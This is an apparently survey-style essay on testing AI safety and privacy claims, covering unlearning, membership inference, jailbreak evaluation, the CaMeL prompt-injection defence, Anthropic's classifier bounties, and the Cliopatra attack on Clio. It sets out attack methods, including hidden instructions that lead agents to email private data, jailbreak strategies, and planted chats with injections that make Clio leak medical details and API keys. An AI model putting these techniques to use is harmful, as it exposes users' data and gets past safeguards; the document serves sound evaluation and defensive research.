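A model that stops answering questions about a virus may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have been trained not to output it. Researchers test which is true by trying to get the answers another way. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods by rewording the questions or putting five worked examples before them, which in some cases raised accuracy more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. This is strong evidence that the knowledge had survived, since unrelated data couldn't have retaught it.

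Other evaluators briefly train the model on the removed subject and see how quickly its answers return. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, objected that some such tests teach the model so much that they may hide successful unlearning. They also found that many evaluations rely on spurious correlations, and concluded that current tests may overstate or understate success. They recommended that tests add as little new information as possible.

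Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test that largely avoids reteaching the model the facts it is tested on. They divided the facts the model was supposed to have lost into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess the second from the first, then trained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. For facts learned during pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, so a model that once scored 80% would return to about 70%.

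*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that several unlearning methods suppressed answers that a separate decoder could still read from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A decoder trained on the answers might supply some of them itself, so such a test needs a control, such as applying the same decoder to a model that never saw the facts. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) checks whether unlearning damages other knowledge by separately examining the target concept, related knowledge that the model should keep, and unrelated material.

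Developers can make a testable claim without settling on a perfect reference model. They might claim that nobody can spend less than $1,000 training the model on 500 facts about the subject and get it to answer questions about another 500 independent facts better than by guessing. Deeb and Roger's method could refute that claim. A company that keeps its model's parameters private might make the weaker claim that users can't get the answers by asking the model questions. That would no longer be enough if the company published the model, because anyone could then retrain it.

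### Proving that a work was used

In several lawsuits, authors and publishers have accused AI companies of training on their work without permission. Some researchers have proposed membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argued that this evidence is unsound because nobody can establish the test's false positive rate, which is how often it would wrongly indicate that a company had used the work.

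Privacy auditors measure the test's false alarm rate by retraining, but an author can't retrain a commercial model and usually doesn't know what else was in its training data. Researchers have therefore run the test on other works that the model can't have seen and counted the false alarms. That count applies to the disputed work only if the work resembles a random draw from the same source as the others.

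Texts published after the company finished collecting data are a popular choice for comparison, since they can't have been in the training set. Suppose a newspaper tests its articles from 2016 against articles from 2023. The model may predict the 2016 articles better because its training data included other texts about the events of that year. The test might give no false alarms on the 2023 articles and still wrongly identify most of the 2016 ones as training data. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which researchers could easily tell the two groups of texts apart even without a model trained on either. When researchers removed these differences, the membership tests hardly worked.

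Other researchers tried to narrow the time gap by comparing scientific papers from the month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after. This makes the groups more alike, but it can't show whether the model was trained on older works. The company may also have collected its scientific papers a year before the cutoff, in which case neither group was in the training data.

A publisher could instead compare an article with its unpublished drafts, but the final version is usually more polished, and publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia mentions Harry Potter often. A model may also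 be able to summarise a book because other sources discuss it, so a good summary doesn't prove that the company trained the model on the book.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble records that were. They imagined an auditor presenting such a test in court, where the accused company could discredit it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar records.

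### Randomly chosen strings

A publisher can get a valid test by planning for it before publication. Zhang and colleagues suggest picking a string at random from a large set of candidates and hiding it in the page. Later, the publisher computes how likely the model finds each candidate and ranks them. If the test reports "used" whenever the real string is among the top k of N candidates, then

false positive rate ≤ k/N.

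If the company didn't train on the string, the model doesn't depend on which of the N candidates the publisher picked at random, so the real string has at most a k/N chance of ranking in the top k. The publisher doesn't need to retrain anything, because the randomness comes from the choice of string. With nine-digit numbers, there are a billion candidates, so the real one has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten million by luck. To save computation, the publisher can compare the real string with 999 other candidates drawn at random. The real string would then have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first by luck.

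The bound also depends on the publisher's honesty. A publisher who picked the string after querying the model could choose one that already ranked highly, so a court would want proof that the string was chosen at random beforehand. Someone who plants 1,000 strings should expect about one to succeed by luck, and would have to disclose the other 999 results along with the best one. The string should also be meaningless and hidden from readers, so that nobody quotes it. If another website copies the whole page, the test may show that the company trained on the string but not where the company got it. A company could also remove hidden text before training, which would make the test miss real use but wouldn't cause false accusations.

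A publisher can watermark text by using a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then slightly favouring words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text also produces those words more often, and a statistical test can detect this even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

Neither method helps with a novel that is already in print. Its author can still try to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues consider this convincing if the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt is too short to reveal it, because a model would rarely produce such a passage by chance. They leave open how to define the set of plausible continuations needed to calculate that chance. A famous passage may also appear in reviews and collections of quotations, so an obscure page from the middle of the book is better evidence.

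## Language-model safeguards and the problem of defining harm, 2023 to 2026

Chatbot developers have no rule set in advance for deciding whether their safeguards have failed, unlike a publisher who plants a random string to detect whether a company trained on it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with building a weapon, and often add filters that block harmful questions and answers. Users try to get past these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model produce text that its developer wants it to withhold. To judge whether a jailbreak worked, researchers have to decide whether the resulting text is harmful, and they have no agreed definition of harm.

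Rando and colleagues, who made a similar complaint about unlearning, argue that when research on attacks and defences moved from image classifiers to language models, the problems became harder to define and solve, and it became harder to tell whether a solution works. They warn that another decade of work may produce little progress, since even the much simpler problem of defending image classifiers against small pixel changes remains largely unsolved.

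### Harmful text and unlimited inputs

Developers of language models write their policies in ordinary words, for example by prohibiting output that could harm others. An explanation of how a poison affects the body could help a murderer or a medical student. Researchers who disagree about whether such an answer breaks the policy will report different success rates for the same attack.

The input has no natural limit either. Researchers limit pixel changes because the correct label depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the correct label becomes "dog". But a developer wants a chatbot never to give instructions for a bomb, whatever the user types, so any input may count as an attack. Attackers have used role-play, very long prompts and strings of gibberish. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. Nobody would study that attack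 on an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to give wrong labels.

If every input that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, some attacks are trivial. A user can paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, and will learn nothing from the output. By this definition, every model that can copy text is vulnerable, so the claim that a model never produces harmful text is as easy to refute as a claim of robustness against unlimited pixel changes. A tester could count only information that the user didn't supply, but would then have to decide how large a hint the user may give.

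Researchers also lack a reliable way to find the most damaging input. With images, a program that follows the gradient finds better attacks than any person could. Text is made of separate words, which an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts, and people still write better jailbreaks than programs do. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this removes a useful way to detect bad tests. If an unlimited attack fails against an image classifier, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits and against models with no added defence, so a low success rate may reflect only a weak attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated 12 defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. They bypassed most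 of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most.

### A model as the judge

In 2023, researchers often decided whether a jailbreak had worked by searching the answer for certain phrases. Most now ask another language model to judge the answer. Many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge. Human judges don't entirely solve the problem, because most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

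Rando and colleagues also describe a circularity that arises when a defence resembles the judge. Suppose 1,000 jailbreak attempts produce 200 harmful answers, and the judge classifies 160 of them as harmful. If a developer uses the judge as a filter, it blocks those 160 and lets the other 40 through. The judge then classifies none of the remaining answers as harmful, so the measured success rate is 0%.

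Now suppose another developer's filter also catches 160 of the 200, but its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Again 40 harmful answers reach the user, but the judge flags about 32 of them and reports a success rate of 3.2%. The two filters protect users equally well, but the one that shares the judge's mistakes gets a better score. A developer could avoid this by asking people to check a random sample of the answers that got past the filter.

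Automated judges may be much less accurate on jailbreaks than earlier tests suggested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers that open models gave under attack. People rated each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a selection in which half the answers were harmful, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Combining their verdicts didn't solve the problem.

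This sample was harder than a typical one because it contained only answers that a different automated judge had already classified as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals. The human labels measured the model's willingness to help, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful.

A judge's false alarms matter most when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and an attacker submits 10,000 variations of a prompt, the test will almost certainly record a success even if every answer is harmless. To correct for this, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, an attack based on repeated attempts had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. A 2026 survey of jailbreak research, also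 titled *SoK*, found that 20 of 28 studies judged attacks by success rate alone, so false alarms could distort their conclusions.

### The case for working on vague problems

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their own argument, including that the problems have become messy because researchers are finally working on real ones. Researchers could make the problem tidier by letting the attacker add only a short phrase to each question, but real attackers would ignore that limit, much as spammers ignore limits on pixel changes. Some cases are also clear even though the boundary of harm is vague. A chatbot that gives a novice working instructions for a weapon has failed under any sensible definition, and its developer shouldn't wait for the unclear cases to be settled before acting.

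Rando and colleagues accept this as a reason to publish attacks, and agree that showing how people can manipulate a model into producing harmful text is valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. It is a weaker reason to accept vague claims about defences, because an attacker needs only one clear case, while designers who claim that their filter stops harmful answers have to say which answers they mean.

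Jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a chatbot should never give instructions for explosives, whereas a classifier must output the label "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole and never for pictures of cats. But an attacker can split a forbidden question into parts that look harmless, and the developer can't make the chatbot refuse them all without also refusing legitimate questions from chemistry students.

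Another reply is that lower failure rates help people even without a guarantee. Suppose a filter reduces the success rate of a typical jailbreak from 80% to 5%. If most would-be misusers try only once, the filter prevents most of the misuse. This is a strong argument for installing the filter, and a developer can support it by measuring ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the filter stops determined attackers. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer may notice the failed attempts and close the account, but a claim that relies on such monitoring can't be supported by testing the filter alone.

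Newer models also seem harder to misuse. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 tests per model, using hidden instructions to try to hijack a team of AI agents. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against the newer GPT-5.5. This is progress against those attacks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues cautioned that stronger ones might still work, and cited a large contest in which attackers had beaten every leading model. Rando and colleagues likewise accept that average behaviour may have improved, but see little improvement in the worst case. The worst case matters more as models gain more dangerous capabilities.

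They conclude that papers should state whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A loosely defined problem may be acceptable in a paper that exposes a vulnerability, if the danger is clear. For papers that aim to advance understanding, they recommend small, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress.

### Simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2025. They objected that many tests mix up how a model normally behaves with how easily an attack can change that behaviour. Some benchmarks, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. But some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so the models may do it without being attacked. A low score then reflects the developer's choice about copyright more than the model's resistance to attacks.

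Schwinn and colleagues recommended testing one kind of harm at a time instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity in a single score. They also wanted academics to use open models, because companies change their models without notice and experiments on them cannot be repeated later. Shared benchmarks and leaderboards would make results easier to compare. They promised to revisit their arguments after a year or more and invited critics to take part.

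A simple objective might be to keep a random password secret. A developer could put the password in a model's hidden instructions and claim that no user can extract it within 1,000 queries. Checking an answer would require only comparing two strings, so no judge would have to decide what counts as harm. But a method that protects passwords may do nothing to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon, just as resistance to small pixel changes did not carry over well to other changes to an image.

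### CaMeL's rule on data and actions

Success is often easier to define for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent reads while working for another person. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email program. Whatever the attacker writes, a tester can check whether the agent sent a private file to the wrong address.

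In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind used this to make a more precise claim. Their system, CaMeL, limits what the agent can do even if hidden instructions fool a model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have edited. CaMeL proceeds as follows:

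1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program to find the notes, extract the details, fetch the document and send it.
2. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts Bob's address and the document's name.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from the notes keep a record of where they came from.
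5. Before using a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a written policy, which allows or forbids the action.

In 2023, Willison, who named prompt injection, had proposed separating the two models. The DeepMind researchers found a flaw in his design. An attacker could replace Bob's address in the notes with another, and the privileged model would have the document sent to the new address without ever seeing the attacker's text. CaMeL uses tags and policies to counter this. A policy might permit email only to known addresses, or require the user's approval for any others. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes this as protecting the flow of data as well as the sequence of actions.

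Peters-Gill and colleagues state the guarantee formally. The agent may use tools only as set out in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information, and every use must satisfy the policy. Text from an email can determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but can't add a new branch. This claim can be falsified without anyone judging whether an action was harmful. One recorded run in which an injected instruction added a tool call to the plan, or in which the interpreter carried out a forbidden action, would refute it.

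CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover several kinds of harm. A malicious web page can still make the quarantined model produce a false summary, and the user will receive it if the policy permits sending it. The system treats the user as trusted, so it doesn't prevent jailbreaks. If the policy allows email to anyone, CaMeL will let the document go to the attacker. A user can also lose the document by approving a bad request, which doesn't violate the guarantee. The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that users have to write and maintain policies, and that people who see too many requests for approval may start to approve them all.

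### Several agents and fewer completed tasks

CaMeL's designers made their claim about a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. An attacker had hidden a command in the database that held the applications. The coordinating agent obtained the records from a database agent, had them summarised, and included the summary in its instructions to a third agent. The command did not change the first two agents' programs, but the third agent treated it as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

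Each agent had kept its own guarantee, but the team had still leaked the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this can happen in any such team with at least one untrusted source of data, if users can ask the agents to pass results to one another. Their remedy gives agents separate channels for trusted instructions and untrusted data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. The 0.2% is an average, and the proof and the three-agent example show that an attacker who understood the design could succeed more often.

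Agents also complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. On 112 industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Separate channels lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. The agents had no policies beyond the fixed plan, so these figures exclude any further losses from tasks that a strict policy would block.

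*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reported a less favourable result for CaMeL. It had the lowest attack success rate of the defences compared, 2.5% against 17.5% with no defence, but scored only 27.5% for completing tasks. PromptArmor let 7.5% of attacks through and scored 90%. Many customers would prefer PromptArmor on these figures, but its 7.5% describes only the attacks in the test, and a new attack may succeed more often. CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has written yet. Willison considers a filter that stops 99% of attacks inadequate because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

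### Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks

A rule about tools cannot determine whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a chemical weapon. Anthropic instead tried to define a particular kind of failure and paid people to produce it. Its constitutional classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it midway.

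In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. They argued that a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps and can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Of 405 people invited to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. A language model scored each answer by comparing it with a list of key points drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as the average unguarded answer.

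None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions by this standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model provides, no report answered more than five. One report had seemed to succeed, but they traced its apparent success to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer. They disclosed the error but did not count it against the classifiers. That is fair if the claim concerns the classifiers, but a customer relies on the whole system, which had failed for a time.

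The scoring compared each answer with a fixed list, which was less circular than asking a model whether the answer seemed harmful. But participants still scored points by rewording a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, or by getting very long answers that included many of the listed points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. These grading errors made the safeguards look worse than they were, but the grader could also have missed dangerous answers.

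A larger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A system that refused everything would have passed the bounty, so a claim that a system resists jailbreaks means little without a limit on refusals. Anthropic then built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. Against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

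Willison was disappointed that the bounty required a universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reasoning supports this requirement when the attacker is a novice. If a project has ten independent steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each, the chance of getting help with all ten is about 0.6%. But a trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs help only with that step. Because the bounty tested a claim about novices, its result doesn't provide reassurance about experts.

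### The public test

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, over about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic decided that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

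This result doesn't contradict the report on the bounty, which had tested a prototype on other questions. The statement that no participant found a universal jailbreak describes one contest, so no later attack can make it false. Readers care about the stronger claim that nobody can find one, which the public test refuted for the system it covered. Anthropic hadn't made that claim, and had warned when it opened the test that some universal jailbreaks might get through.

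Anthropic called another winning strategy borderline, partly because the participant had to give the model parts of the answer to the final question. Supplying parts of an answer is a milder form of asking a model to repeat a harmful text. The written rules defined a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still had to judge how much help the attacker could give the model.

The automated grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader, and regraded the answers of two participants who had failed only the last question. It left the classifiers unchanged all week, so everyone attacked the same system. Anthropic pointed out that the test was easier than a real attack, because participants learned from the grader when an answer was good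 enough. A real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out.

### New tests in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of successors to these filters at Anthropic. In new tests of the previous design, participants found four jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours, that drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on every question. Some worked by scattering a question through a longer text or having the model answer in disguised language. Such disguises can make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them reduced a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

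The researchers replaced the input filter with one that reads each answer together with the question. Participants found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to the new version, about half the rate for the old one, where they found 13 in 695,000. The difference could easily be luck, because if both versions were equally weak, the new one would still have shown two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time.

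The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. This is an easier test for the defence than the 2025 bounty, where a jailbreak that got half that detail on every question would have defeated the earlier system. The same result wouldn't contradict the new claim.

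Cunningham and colleagues also show why an unbroken challenge isn't proof of security. The bounty for an intermediate version had likewise produced no jailbreak that answered every question in full detail, but experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues disclosed this only in a footnote, though it is more informative about determined attackers than the bounty result is.

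Other companies have adopted similar contests. Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against biological misuse. Researchers had to apply and OpenAI chose who could take part, so an unclaimed prize would mean little unless the company published how many people tried and for how long. In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest for attacks on AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

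*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. A cost estimate makes a claim of partial protection testable, and would have done so for InstaHide.

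Also in July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had obtained biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. This needn't conflict with FAR.AI's result, because a model can reveal some information about a biological weapon and still refuse to give reliable help with an attack. The percentages or prices reported for the two tests therefore mean little without knowing what each test counted as a success.

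MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, is trying to standardise such rules. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) builds on a measure called the Resilience Gap, which comes from paired tests of a system with and without jailbreaks. Pairing helps to separate the effect of an attack from a model's ordinary behaviour, as Schwinn and colleagues had wanted. But a model with a small gap can still be unsafe. A model that gives harmful answers 60% of the time without an attack and 65% with one has a difference of five points. A model that goes from 1% to 20% has a difference of 19 points, yet it is much safer in both conditions.

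## Privacy claims about the analysis of user chats, 2024 to 2026

Benchmarks test a chatbot on questions that researchers have chosen, so its developer has to analyse users' chats to learn what people use it for. Those chats may contain medical histories, legal troubles or business plans. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to analyse chats without having its analysts read them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that announced the tool, compared it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for in aggregate. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

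### How Clio works

Clio turns a large sample of chats into short descriptions of what groups of people are doing. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explained in *Clio* (2024), it works in five steps:

1. A small language model reads each chat and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and an algorithm called k-means groups answers with similar numbers into clusters.
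3. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit private details.
5. A final model rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

If a woman names her father and his town in a chat and asks about his lung cancer, Clio's first step might reduce the chat to "get advice about a relative's cancer", and an analyst would see only a cluster about cancer treatment. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it omits the third and fifth steps and can trace results to accounts, so the privacy claims don't cover that use.

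Tamkin and colleagues claimed that Clio's output does "not contain or reveal any private user information". They counted information as private if it could identify a person, a small group such as a village of 100 people, or a particular organisation. They considered formal guarantees such as differential privacy hard to apply to rich descriptions in ordinary language, and instead relied on several imperfect layers of protection. Together, these layers reduced errors to "undetectable levels" in their own tests.

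### The 2024 tests

The main test used 5,000 chats and an automated auditor, a language model that rated text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A rating of 3 was acceptable and meant that the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. The auditor gave about 10% of the raw chats a 1 or 2, and this share fell to about 1.5% after the first step. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

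Tamkin and colleagues also tested the auditor on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly. But Clio's last layer is the same kind of model, so both the layer and the test would miss a leak that the auditor can't detect. The sample of 5,000 chats was also small. If it formed 100 clusters, finding no leaks would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to 3%.

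The test also did not include an attacker. Tamkin and colleagues discussed the risks that personal details might get through several of Clio's privacy layers and that Clio might reveal something about a whole community. They did not discuss users who write chats to make Clio leak private information.

Simple safeguards can look very effective in tests where nobody attacks them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 artificial chats. Summaries that quoted the chats leaked these strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. A minimum cluster size of 25 and a program that deleted text matching known patterns cut the number of leaking clusters to zero. However, the program had patterns for the planted strings, and the test counted only exact copies.

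### Cliopatra's privacy game

In 2026 Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, in *Cliopatra*, tested a copy of Clio against an attacker who can add chats. Their experiment was a security game:

1. The challenger invents a patient with an age, a gender, some symptoms and one of 47 diseases. A language model writes a chat for this patient, and the challenger mixes it with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection.
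2. The attacker learns the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and receives the list of diseases. The attacker also knows how Clio works, including its minimum cluster size of 50, and can query the models it uses.
3. The attacker adds 49 chats.
4. The challenger runs Clio and gives the attacker the cluster descriptions.
5. The attacker names a disease, and wins if it is the patient's.

The planted chats mention the same age, gender and symptom as the patient's chat, so k-means tends to put them in the same cluster. Because 49 chats are one short of the minimum, the cluster is normally kept only if the patient's chat joins it. The planted chats also contain prompt injections, which are instructions to Clio's models meant to get the planted text through the first step unchanged and then make the larger model include the patient's medical history in the description.

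Annamalai and colleagues ran the game for 100 invented patients with each of four model families. A language model that knew only the patient's age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time. The table shows the attacker's results when it had to answer every time and when it could answer only if a description matched the patient and named a disease.

| Models in the copy of Clio | Correct when always answering | Answered when allowed to decline | Correct among those answers |
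|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline result, nearly 100% precision on up to 65% of the chats, comes from Qwen, which Anthropic doesn't use in Clio. With Claude models, the cautious attacker answered for 17 patients and was right about all of them. Seventeen answers are too few to establish 100% precision, since a true precision of 80% could also produce this result. The attack's design is a better reason to trust the answers, because when a description names a disease, a real chat has usually completed the cluster.

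The attack also worked on secrets other than diseases. An attacker who knew the company's name recovered the user's API key, a password for software, for 56 of 100 chats about building an app. The key was an easy target because the chats included requests for it to appear unchanged.

### The layers that failed

Clio's first layer failed even without any action by the attacker. With Claude models, 49% of the extracted answers still included the patient's disease and 53% included the patient's gender. The minimum cluster size failed because Clio could not distinguish 49 planted chats from chats by 49 different people. The larger model often followed the planted instructions when it wrote the description.

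The final check, the auditor, did worst. In a version of the experiment where it knew five symptoms, the cautious attacker extracted 163 diseases across the four model families. The auditor flagged none of the descriptions and gave more than half of them the best possible rating. Replacing the auditor with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than some of those in the test, made no difference.

If four privacy layers failed independently and each missed one leak in ten, only one leak in 10,000 would get past them all. Tamkin and colleagues had warned that failures might be correlated, and an attacker can cause this by writing one message to defeat every layer.

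The auditor's ratings may have been correct on its own scale. Thousands of men aged 47 have trouble breathing, so an ordinary reader couldn't identify one of them from such a description, but the attacker could, having written the other 49 chats. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's instructions to its models mention names, addresses and similar details but not diseases, but argue that the 2024 paper promised much more than the removal of names. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) similarly object that researchers usually judge anonymisation tools by how many identifiers the tools remove, which doesn't show whether someone can still work out who a text is about.

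### A copy of Clio and invented patients

Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's servers. They built the copy from Clio's published description and used a newer Claude model in place of one that Anthropic had retired. For ethical reasons, they targeted invented patients instead of real users. The patients' chats resembled medical questions in WildChat, but no one can tell from the results how many of Claude's actual users were at risk.

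The attack also weakened as the number of chats grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker answered for 26% of patients among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. All the answers were correct, but the 2% was only two patients. In a sample of millions, a stranger with the target's age, gender and symptoms might complete the cluster instead, and the attacker would attribute the wrong disease to the target.

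Annamalai and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the minimum cluster size. When they planted 1,000 chats among 100,000, the patient's chat still joined the planted ones in 9% of cases with Claude models. But the larger model reads only 50 chats from a cluster, so the patient's chat would be among them about 5% of the time.

### Urania's guarantee

Urania, a system from Google, does the same job as Clio with differential privacy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on a language model following instructions. Urania finds the centres of its clusters with a differentially private version of k-means, and adds random noise to the cluster sizes before discarding small clusters. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds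 noise to the counts, and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the description. For a fixed keyword list, the total is

ε = ε(clusters) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords).

If ε(keywords) is 1, the noise typically changes each count by about 5, so nobody can tell whether one particular chat added 1. An instruction planted in a chat can influence which keywords the model picks for that chat, but it can't make the final model copy a sentence from another user's chat, because the final model isn't given the chats.

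This protection makes the descriptions less informative. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats. Without noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics the simplified Clio found. It covered 72% with a total ε of 17, including 1 for choosing the keyword list, and only 8% with a total ε of 5. One chat about whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model chose Urania's summaries over the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but when it scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

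Liu and colleagues also ran a small leakage test at ε = 21. They tried to detect whether one medical chat was among about 100 others, and scored the result on a scale where 0.5 means random guessing. Urania scored 0.53 and the simplified Clio 0.58, a difference that could be chance with only 200 runs. The test made a system like Clio look nearly safe, but Cliopatra later showed how much a better attack could extract.

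Annamalai and colleagues also tried Cliopatra on Urania, using the list of diseases as the keyword list, which favours the attacker. At ε = 25, the cautious attacker's precision fell to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models, because the noise often put an unrelated disease in the description. At ε = 50, it was between 58% and 100%. Since ε = 25 guarantees almost nothing, the improvement at that setting is only an empirical result, like the low leakage of DP-SGD with a very large ε. Kairouz worked on both Cliopatra and Urania, which is relevant to the comparison but doesn't affect the measurements.

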